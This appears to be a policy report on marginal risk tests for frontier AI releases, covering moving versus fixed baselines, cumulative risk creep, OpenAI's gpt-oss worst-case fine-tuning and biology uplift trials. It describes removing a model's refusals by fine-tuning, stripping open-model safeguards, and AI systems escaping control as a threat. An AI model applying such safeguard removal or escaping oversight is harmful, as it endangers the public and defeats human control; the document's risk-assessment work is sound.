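# Fixed reference points for marginal AI risk tests: no-AI control arms, dated snapshots and absolute caps

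## What a marginal risk test measures, and against what

Marginal risk is the amount by which an AI model raises the risk of some harm above what it would be without the model. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, estimate it when they decide whether to release a new model and how heavily to guard it. They focus on severe harms, such as attacks with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. The situation "without the model" can be defined in several different ways.

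### Risk, thresholds and safety frameworks

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Absolute risk is the expected harm, or the probability of a stated harm, from all sources together. For example, the chance of a biological attack next year that kills more than 1,000 people is an absolute risk, and it includes attacks by people who never use AI.

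Some older industries put numerical limits directly on risk. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this sort. Several instead had capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. One example is the ability to guide someone with little training through producing a known chemical weapon. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as refusals, monitoring, limits on access, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft.

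A safety framework is a company's published policy that lists thresholds and commits the company to a response if a model crosses one. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both belong. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted thirteen organizations with a framework by October 2025. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that some developers stop a release when a model crosses a capability threshold, while others set a series of thresholds and prescribe safeguards for each.

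Companies test for capability as a stand-in for risk because capability is easier to measure. The harm a dangerous capability causes also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what resources they have, and how well prepared society is.

### The subtraction

The calculation itself is simple:

marginal risk = risk with the model available − risk in the baseline

The baseline is the situation the assessor compares the model with. A release rule also needs a tolerance, which is the largest increase over the baseline that it accepts from one release. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points, and that number is the tolerance.

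They also argue that an assessor should express the increase in absolute terms and not as a percentage of the baseline. They compare heart attacks with shark attacks: if deaths from both rise by 5%, the rise in heart attack deaths does far more harm. Suppose that heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year in some country and sharks kill 20. The same 5% then means 5,000 extra deaths in one case and a single extra death in the other. (The phrase "absolute terms" concerns the units. An increase of two percentage points is still a marginal risk, not an absolute one.)

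Another problem with percentages is that they let each release add more risk when the baseline risk is higher. A rule that accepts increases of up to 5% of the baseline allows an extra 0.05 percentage points when the baseline risk is 1%, and an extra 0.5 points when it is 10%.

Measuring marginal risk by subtracting a baseline works better for some risks than others. Cyberattacks happened long before language models, so an assessor can estimate a baseline for them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a written attack scenario and estimates each of its parameters for a world in which attackers do not use language models, drawing on historical rates, incident reports and expert judgment. It then estimates the same scenario with language models in use, and the difference between the two estimates is the marginal risk. Loss of control over an AI system has no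 such history, so the baseline is zero or close to zero, and nearly all of the risk counts as marginal.

Much of the evidence that companies collect measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than in the baseline condition. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes the usual design, in which researchers compare a group given AI tools with a control group that has basic internet access but no AI. If 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 35 of 100 complete it with the internet and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift is narrower than risk, because turning those 15 points into a change in the probability of an attack takes further assumptions about how many people would try and what else could stop them.

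The word "uplift" is used in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a paper from the research organization RAND, in which uplift covers any gain in human performance from access to AI, with usage at the UK's AI Safety Institute, where uplift studies concern harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI rarely used the word, but when it did, it meant the change in performance from one version of a model to the next. That usage takes the earlier model as the baseline and leaves people out of the comparison.

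### Where the test came from

The marginal framing entered the AI debate mainly through an argument about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After release, a developer cannot withdraw such a model or see what people do with their copies. By early 2024 governments were deciding how to treat these models. A US executive order had called for a report on their benefits and risks, and the European Union had negotiated a partial exemption for them in its AI Act. Some researchers had shown that open language models could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, while others pointed out that the same information was already on the internet. Both groups were correct, but their findings did not establish whether releasing the models made an attack more likely.

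Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed that the debate should turn on what a release adds. They borrowed from threat modeling in computer security and set out six things for an assessor to establish:

1. The threat: which misuse is at issue, how it would happen, who would attempt it and with what resources.
2. The existing risk: how much of this harm occurs, or could occur, without open models.
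3. The existing defenses, both technical (spam filters) and legal (criminal penalties).
4. The evidence of marginal risk, given that existing risk and those defenses.
5. The ease of defending against whatever new risk appears, including defenses that AI itself makes possible.
6. The uncertainties and assumptions behind all of the above.

The subtraction happens only in the fourth step, and an uplift result provides only part of the evidence for it. A model might help people write convincing phishing emails and still add little risk if mail filters catch those emails as reliably as ones people write without AI.

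Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show an increased marginal risk. In two preliminary assessments of their own, they judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made it far easier for non-experts to produce such images of a specific person, and good defenses were hard to find.

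They also listed three limits of the method: it does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, it covers only risks that somebody has already thought of, and it does not get the companies involved to coordinate. They did not fix a single baseline either. The comparison could be with pre-existing technologies, closed models "or other relevant reference points", including hypothetical ones. That flexibility was useful for their question, which was whether to release a model's weights or keep the model behind a company's servers, but it becomes awkward once companies apply the test to one release after another.

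The idea spread fast. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that assessors should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk, relative to closed models or other technologies. A few months later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied the idea to foundation models in general, open or closed. It urged policymakers to center their reasoning on whether these models pose risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines.

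### Why developers prefer a difference to a total

Absolute risk is very hard to estimate. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, as Williams and colleagues note, so there is little evidence for estimating their probability. Koessler and colleagues add that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. A company that had to state the total yearly probability of a biological attack would mostly be guessing.

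A developer can test whether novices do better at a laboratory task with its model than without it, even if it doesn't know how many terrorists there are. It would need that number to express the result in deaths or percentage points of catastrophe risk, but the difference alone is informative for ranking models or spotting a large jump.

European transport regulation offers a precedent in GAMAB, a principle known by its French initials, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. It is stricter than a marginal test with a tolerance because it allows no increase in risk. A tolerance permits a small increase with each release, and these can add up over many releases.

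### Which baseline

Williams and colleagues list four baselines that an assessor of a frontier model might choose.

- Human performance: the assessor sets the model's results on a task beside those of people on the same task. This differs from an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who do not.
- The state of the world at an earlier date, for example the models available in 2023.
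- The company's own previous model. The UK institute evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against its predecessor in this way in 2024.
- A competitor's model that is already on the market.

Koessler and colleagues point out that if the baseline includes current AI systems, someone must still decide whether to count the company's own earlier models or only those of its rivals. They also ask whether to include systems that competitors will probably release soon. They see a danger in doing so, because each company could then behave recklessly and justify it by saying that the others are about to do the same.

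Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two types of baseline: a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available and so moves whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. They reviewed frontier developers' safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently specify which type they used. They recommend that developers state this clearly.

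The distinction is useful but slightly imprecise, because Alaga and Chen give "2023-level technology" as an example of a pre-AI baseline, and people in 2023 already had ChatGPT and GPT-4. Comparing with people who have no AI can produce different numbers from comparing with people who have 2023's AI, even though both baselines are fixed.

Other reviews found the same looseness. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that its members took varied approaches, only some of them fixed in time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds refer to increases in human ability without specifying whether the humans in the baseline already have AI help. Such a threshold can become harder to cross each year even if its wording stays the same. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends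 comparing a model with standard tools such as internet search, not with every other available model, because some widely available models already lack adequate safeguards and can cause significant harm.

The choice of baseline can change the result of a marginal risk test, as an invented case shows. Suppose a company wants to release a model called M, and the harm is a cyberattack that blacks out a large city for a week. With M available, the probability of such an attack in a given year is 2.0%. It would be 1.0% if attackers had no AI, 1.2% if they had only the tools that existed at the end of 2023, and 1.9% if they had the best competing model now on sale. The company's rule allows an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points.

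| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Risk with M | Marginal risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points | Fails |
| Tools of end-2023 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.8 points | Fails |
| Best competing model | 1.9% | 2.0% | 0.1 points | Passes |

Every row describes the same model, M, and the same 2.0% risk to the city. The company could truthfully publish any of the three marginal figures. If it wrote only that M "does not significantly increase risk", readers could not tell that this is true relative to the competing model but not relative to the other two baselines.

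The competing-model row is also the only one that changes when another company releases a model. Once M is on sale, the next company can use 2.0% as its baseline. This is a moving baseline because it includes each newly released model. Proposals for avoiding its effects rely on anchors, which are reference points that new releases do not change. A no-AI control arm is the group in an uplift trial that does the task without AI models, usually with ordinary internet access. A dated snapshot is a baseline made of the tools and models available on a stated date. An absolute cap is a ceiling on total risk that applies alongside the marginal test, even if a single release adds little.

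## How total risk rises when the baseline moves

A moving baseline does harm only over a series of releases, because each model that passes becomes part of what the next developer compares with. An invented example shows the arithmetic.

### Ten releases that all pass

Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds in 1% of attempts when the attackers have no AI. Ten models come out one after another, from any mix of companies, and each raises the success rate by 0.5 percentage points over the model before it. Every developer follows the same rule, which allows a release if it adds no more than 0.6 points over the model most useful to attackers among those already available.

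| Release | Success rate with the best earlier model | Success rate with the new model | Increase under the rule | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% (no AI) | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 3 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 5.5% | 6.0% | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

All ten pass with 0.1 points to spare, and the success rate ends at 6%. If people attempt the attack 200 times a year throughout, successful attacks rise from 2 a year to 12, even though nobody broke the rule or misreported a result.

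In general, write R₀ for the risk without AI and dᵢ for the amount that release number i adds. After n releases the total risk is:

Rₙ = R₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The rule keeps each release's added risk, d, at or below the tolerance T, but it doesn't limit the sum of these increases. It therefore guarantees only that total risk after n releases, Rₙ, is at most R₀ + n × T. If R₀ is 1% and T is 0.6 percentage points, this limit is 7% after ten releases and 31% after fifty.

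The rule therefore limits how much risk each release can add, but not the total. A single model that raised the success rate from 1% to 6% would fail, because it would add 5 percentage points and the rule allows only 0.6. Ten successive releases that each added 0.5 points would all pass and reach the same 6%. A developer whose next model would add 1.0 point could also pass by first releasing a weaker version that adds half as much. Because the tolerance applies per release rather than per year, an industry that releases models twice as often can add risk twice as fast.

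The drift depends on the increases staying roughly the same size. If each release added half as much as the one before (0.5 points, then 0.25, then 0.125), the total would never reach 2%. That could happen on a task where better models soon stop helping, but the rule doesn't require the increases to shrink.

### Proportional increases, and small ones that tests miss

The picture gets worse if each release raises the risk by a fixed percentage of the baseline. With a proportional increase of g per release, the formula becomes:

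Rₙ = R₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

If g is 20%, the first release adds 0.2 percentage points and the tenth adds 1.0. The success rate after ten releases is 6.2%, close to the result in the main example. After twenty it is 38%, whereas steps of 0.5 points would have brought it to 11%. If g is 50%, the first release adds 0.5 points, as in the main example, but the success rate reaches 58% after ten releases. Real success rates cannot exceed 100% and would eventually level off, so the formula describes only the early part of the rise.

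Measurement error can also hide rising risk. Suppose the developer of the first model runs a trial in which 1,000 people attempt a harmless stand-in for the attack without AI and another 1,000 attempt it with the model. The expected result is 10 successes without AI and 15 with the model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −0.5 to +1.5 points, so the developer could truthfully report no statistically significant increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of 0.5 points, the trial would need about 7,700 people in each group. To have the same chance of detecting the whole rise from 1% to 6%, it would need only a little over 200 in each. Ten comparisons could therefore all find no significant increase, even though one modest comparison with the starting point would clearly show the rise.

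*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, describes two ways to deal with this uncertainty. An assessor can check that the average measured uplift is below the threshold, or that the upper end of its confidence interval is. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the paper recommends a larger sample. In the trial above, the average (0.5 points) passes and the upper end (1.5 points) fails. The stricter check is safer, but it requires a very large and expensive trial when the measured increase is close to the tolerance. If the increase is 0.5 points and the tolerance is 0.6, the trial needs roughly 95,000 people per group before the upper end falls below the tolerance. No developer will run a trial of that size, so in practice assessors use intermediate tasks and benchmark scores, which show bigger differences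 between models but are less closely connected to real attacks.

An exaggerated baseline also makes a new model's contribution look smaller than it is. Williams and colleagues point out that a company may have to rely on what its rivals have published about their own models, and that these accounts can be exaggerated.

### Why the baseline does not come back down

In principle, the baseline could also fall, if the developer of the best available model withdrew it and left only older, weaker ones. This can happen with closed models, because they run on servers that the developer controls. If the sixth release in the example were closed and its developer shut it down, the success rate would drop from 4.0% to 3.5%.

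If the sixth release is an open-weight model, people already have copies, and 4.0% becomes the floor for every later comparison. As the *International AI Safety Report* noted in 2025, a developer cannot ensure that all the copies receive safety updates. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional", meaning that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

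An open model's safeguards do little to keep the baseline low. Users can remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Most attackers would not need the skill to do this themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then download. An open release therefore adds to the baseline whatever the model can do without its safeguards, possibly after extra training in a dangerous subject.

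The baseline can also jump when a developer releases a model without applying any marginal risk test. Suppose the first model has raised the success rate to 1.5%, and a careless company then publishes weights that raise it to 3.5%. A careful company has an unreleased model that would raise it to 4.0%. Before the careless release, that model would have added 2.5 points and failed the test. Now it adds only 0.5 points and passes, so the careful company can release it without breaking its own rule.

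This one-way movement applies to the tools attackers can get. Risk also depends on defenses, which can improve when software makers fix vulnerabilities and companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Open models can help defenders too, since they can run and adapt them on their own machines. If better defenses halved the success rate of every attack in the example, the series would end at 3% instead of 6%. Whether that happens depends on how fast defenders adapt, and comparing one model with another does not improve defenses.

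The Berkeley researchers treat open and closed releases differently mainly because an open release can't be reversed. They accept that comparing a new model with others on the market can help estimate what its release would add, but they object to making this the only comparison. They say the release of an open-weight model must not depend on how it compares with earlier open-weight releases, a practice they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy."

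The researchers also warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, citing the rising number of models released each year. In their main example, however, each release adds the same amount of risk, so risk rises linearly with the number of releases. Growth over time would then be exponential only if the yearly number of releases rose by a roughly constant percentage. If each release instead raised risk by a constant percentage, growth would be exponential even with the same number of releases every year. For open-weight models, the researchers advise leaving a margin of safety, for instance by setting a capability threshold halfway to the level of a human expert rather than at that level.

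### "Risk creep" and the "boiling frog"

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, calls this drift "risk creep", in which several models each add too little to cross a threshold for new risk, but the small increases compound into significant growth. The admission carries some weight because several of the Forum's own members use baselines that move. When the Forum surveyed them in June 2025, Microsoft was measuring what a model adds beyond currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta was asking whether a model enables outcomes that people could not achieve with existing resources, including other frontier models. Under either approach, a release that expands what people can do raises the baseline and makes the next release easier to approve.

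The Forum did not settle which baseline to use. It suggested that developers might commit to safety standards at least as strict as those current across the industry, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. That could keep safeguards from weakening, but it would not stop the series in the example, because ten developers with equally strict safeguards can still release ten increasingly capable models.

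Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, which they apply more to safeguards than to model ability. Several companies each loosen their protections slightly and reasonably judge their own contribution to be small, while the total risk grows without anyone noticing. The 0.5 points in the example could therefore come from a more capable model, weaker refusals, or both.

In the frog story nobody notices the rise, but this does not follow from the arithmetic. Whether anyone notices depends on who is measuring. An agency that estimated the attack's success rate every year would easily see it go from 1% to 6%. Williams and colleagues similarly say that the effect is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

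Alaga and Chen warn in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that the risk each model adds may look acceptable while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They want developers to be ready to reduce the cumulative risk by then. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities calls for a different release threshold.

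Another part of the framework by Tse and colleagues, however, still uses a moving comparison. It sets the amount of scrutiny by comparing a model with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them requires the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one level with them requires standardized evaluation, and one well below them requires only lighter measures. In the example, an open model that brings success to 4.0% would get the most intensive scrutiny when the best closed model is at 3.5%, but only a lighter check once closed models have reached 6.0%, even though it would be no less useful to an attacker.

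Even the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the increase beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. Taken literally, this definition means the baseline moves with every release.

### The gpt-oss release

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. The evidence it published with them is the most detailed public account of a company comparing its models with existing ones to help decide whether to release the weights.

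Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, considered this flawed in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* because a determined attacker would not use the model as released. To simulate such an attacker, they fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed the attacker had real technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

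They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without hurting its general ability. Then they trained it further in biology, using specialist material and giving it a web browser, and in cybersecurity, having it practice on puzzles from hacking competitions.

OpenAI compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the model. Where possible, it also compared the scores with those of human experts.

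In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on the rest of OpenAI's own tests. It was generally the strongest open model, though often not by much. It was level with Kimi K2 on one test, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on another, and too close to the three other open models to separate on a third. Its lead over the other open models was statistically significant on a new set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. On four more tests, run with help from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with a browser.

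In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. No version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3, and no model could complete an attack on the simulated networks without hints.

These results helped OpenAI answer two questions before the release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach "High" capability, a threshold in the company's safety framework. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss model card*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach this threshold. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model already came close.

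Wallace and colleagues say that the findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights, and that OpenAI emphasized the comparison with existing technology more than in its earlier releases because it could not meaningfully intervene afterward. METR (2025), a research organization that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the fine-tuning method for OpenAI but did not assess the merits of releasing the weights.

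So gpt-oss had to pass a capability threshold test as well as a comparison with its rivals, and only the comparison is subject to the drift in the ten-release example. Some of the tests in that comparison had confidence intervals several points wide, about the size of the differences between the models. The team also did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The assessment of gpt-oss is more cautious as a result, because the model's contribution looks larger than it was. A later developer that did fine-tune the rivals would find a higher baseline, so its own model could be more capable and still pass the comparison.

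The baseline also moved during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after the SecureBio analysis was complete, so its tests did not include them.

Wallace and colleagues write that developers of open-weight models should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise push the frontier to High or beyond without any single clear jump. They add that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

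No one has documented such a series. No later release is known to have used gpt-oss or a successor to it as the stated baseline for its approval. This is only weak evidence that such series never occur, since developers often do not say what they compared a model with. Tse and colleagues found in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and models.

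Open models have become more capable since then. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports tests by the nonprofit SaferAI on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. On cybersecurity and biology tasks, it was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Any developer that now compares a new model with the best open one starts from a much higher baseline than OpenAI did in August 2025. But marginal tests may not have caused this rise, because developers that never applied such a test could have produced the same result.

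Z.AI took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. It let vetted security partners examine the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging a release like this gives a developer time to halt it. But once the weights are out, GLM-5.3 is part of the baseline like any other open model.

### The case for a moving baseline

When a developer is deciding whether to release a finished model, it makes sense to ask what would change if the model were held back. In the example, attackers can already get a model that gives them a 5.5% success rate, so holding back the tenth model would keep the rate at 5.5% instead of 6.0%. A comparison with a world without AI would attribute a 5-point increase to the tenth model, even though 4.5 of those points would remain whatever its developer did. The developer might then give up large benefits,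 or build costly safeguards, to try to prevent harm that it can't.

Anthropic and OpenAI have used this reasoning to justify competitor clauses, which let a company lower its safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. The reasoning applies equally to ordinary release decisions.

A moving baseline can also show when a new model is an improvement. Suppose millions of people use a chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, and a new model does so half as often. The new model adds risk compared with no AI, but it reduces risk compared with the chatbot people already use, so blocking it would be perverse.

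Risk also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, as laboratory equipment gets cheaper and political conflicts start and end. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a standard fixed in, say, 2023 and never adjusted does not account for these changes. If cheaper equipment alone raised the success rate from 1% to 2%, an assessor who still used the old 1% would wrongly attribute the rise to AI.

The Forum's other objection is that if a company holds to a fixed standard while its competitors do not, it may fall behind and find the standard impossible to maintain. Its customers would then move to less careful developers.

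### Ten correct answers and a wrong total

The reasoning about the tenth model is correct for that release alone, as it was for each of the nine before it. Each developer could truthfully say that holding back would change the success rate by only 0.5 points, but if all ten had held back, it would have changed by 5. Anyone choosing a rule for the whole industry has to consider the 5-point total, because the rule allows every release that meets it.

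The 0.5 points can understate how much even a single release raises total risk. Suppose the third developer holds its model back, so that the best model available stays at 2.0%. The fourth model, at 3.0%, would then add 1.0 point and fail the test. So the third release added 0.5 points and also allowed the fourth to pass. A developer that counts only the 0.5 points assumes that the others will release their models regardless, which is false if they follow the same rule.

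The argument is even weaker when the earlier models are the company's own. A company that made all ten models cannot treat the first nine as outside its control.

The online forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that there are only three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so on a naive estimate one developer's marginal risk is only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is a serious chance of catastrophe, a tenth of it is still a great deal. The post also objects that judging releases by marginal risk makes it normal not to cooperate, when developers ought to be coordinating to avoid building AI that poses unacceptable risks.

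The reasoning also assumes that a new model adds little risk if an equally dangerous one is already available. Williams and colleagues say that, for misuse, this holds only if attackers know about the existing model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the last condition unlikely because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone.

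The assumption fails outright for some risks. If each of ten models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.6%, and the tenth model adds 0.9 percentage points of that. Comparing the tenth model with the ninth would show no increase, because it is no more dangerous. Accidents are similar, because the harm grows with the number of people who use a faulty model. A comparison with the best available model suits risks where an attacker picks one tool and the others make no difference.

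The baseline should reflect changes unrelated to AI, but it does not have to include new models to do so. An assessor can measure the no-AI success rate again each year. If cheaper equipment has raised that rate from 1% to 2%, the baseline becomes 2%, and the full increase from AI still counts as marginal risk.

The competitive objection is harder to answer. If one of the ten developers stops and the other nine carry on, the success rate ends at about 5.5% instead of 6.0%. The developer that stopped has lost its customers and lowered the rate by only half a percentage point. Only a rule that binds most of the ten can prevent most of the rise.

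## Measuring a model against people who have no AI

A no-AI control arm keeps the baseline from rising with each release, because a new model can't help people who don't have access to it. In an uplift trial, which works much like a drug trial, researchers compare this group with people who can use the model.

### How an uplift trial works

The largest public trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research organization Active Site ran it to test whether language models help beginners with hands-on laboratory biology. The details below come from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

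The team advertised around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events. It accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, because it was concerned with the threat from novices. It enrolled 153 people, mostly undergraduates, half of them from biology-related fields. Everyone then took the same four-hour course in using language models, so that the two groups would start equally familiar with them.

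An independent statistician used a computer program to randomly assign 77 people to the group with AI and 76 to the control group. Random assignment tends to even out differences in talent and motivation. If participants had picked their own group, the most motivated might all have chosen AI, and their success could have come from their motivation.

The control group could use search engines, scientific papers, textbooks and videos, and could read online forums but not post on them. The team blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had all of this plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. Neither group could email or message anyone for help. Anthropic, which has run similar trials, says it compares its models with the internet because that is the most accessible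 alternative.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use a harmless substitute. Active Site set five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus, using harmless materials. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included useless ones. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could try each task as often as they liked.

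The graders did not know which group a sample came from. Participants labeled their samples with secret codes, two couriers who did no grading collected them, and the team mixed the two groups' samples before testing them. The statisticians did not know who was in which group either. After the trial ended, the team lowered the pass mark for one task because it found that it had given participants too little material to reach the original mark. The people who made this change could not see which group it would help, so they could not have used it to favor one.

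Finally, the team had registered its main outcome in advance as the share of each group that completed the three core tasks. It counted everyone assigned to a group, including the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Leaving them out could bias the comparison, because if struggling participants quit more often in one group, those who remain will make that group look better than it should.

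### From counts to an estimate

Take the earlier example in which 20 of 100 novices complete a task with the internet alone and 35 of 100 complete it with a model as well. The difference is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 35/20, or 1.75. Another 200 people would not give exactly the same counts, so the trial should also report a confidence interval, a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For a difference between two success rates p₀ and p₁, in groups of n₀ and n₁ people, the usual approximation is:

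(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ )

This gives an estimate of 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 27. A similar calculation puts the ratio between 1.1 and 2.8. The model almost certainly helps, but the effect could be small or large.

Suppose the trial had only 20 people in each group, and 4 and 7 of them succeeded. The difference is still 15 points, but the interval runs from −12 to +42. A trial of this size would detect a true gain of 15 points less than one time in five. Detecting it four times in five takes about 140 people per group, and detecting a gain of 5 points that often takes about 1,100. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Most published uplift trials have had fewer than 20 people per group, so they can detect only very large effects. A finding of "no significant uplift" from one of them is therefore weak evidence of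 safety.

### What novices did in the laboratory

RAND's early 2024 study of biological attack planning found no statistically significant difference between plans made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone. OpenAI's study from the same period tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found small gains from GPT-4 that were also not statistically significant.

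Active Site's trial made the comparison in the laboratory rather than on paper. The three core tasks were completed by 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The counts are consistent with AI changing the completion rate by anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7.

The interval is this wide because almost everyone failed. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The result makes a huge effect unlikely but is weak evidence for or against a moderate one.

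The rest of the data suggests that AI did help somewhat:

- The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, at 69% against 55%, which just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session it was 80% against 63%, which was significant, though this comparison gives up some of the protection of random assignment.
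- More of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks put the effect on a typical task at 1.4 times the control group's success rate, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team devised this analysis after it saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome registered in advance.

Beginners also didn't use the models as well as they could have. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, although all the models could have examined one. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and novices would have had trouble noticing the mistake. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

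Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because both models and people's skill in using them have improved since. The trial was also easier than real life in some ways, because participants were given an equipped laboratory and did the steps separately rather than as one project. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped pay for the trial and advised on it, but had no authority over the design.

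Timing is another problem. The trial ended in August 2025 and the results came out the following February, when the same companies were already selling newer models. A developer that wanted evidence of this quality before releasing a model would have to delay the release by months.

### What novices did at a computer

Trials on a computer are quicker, and they have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each typically did one task, either with AI or without it.

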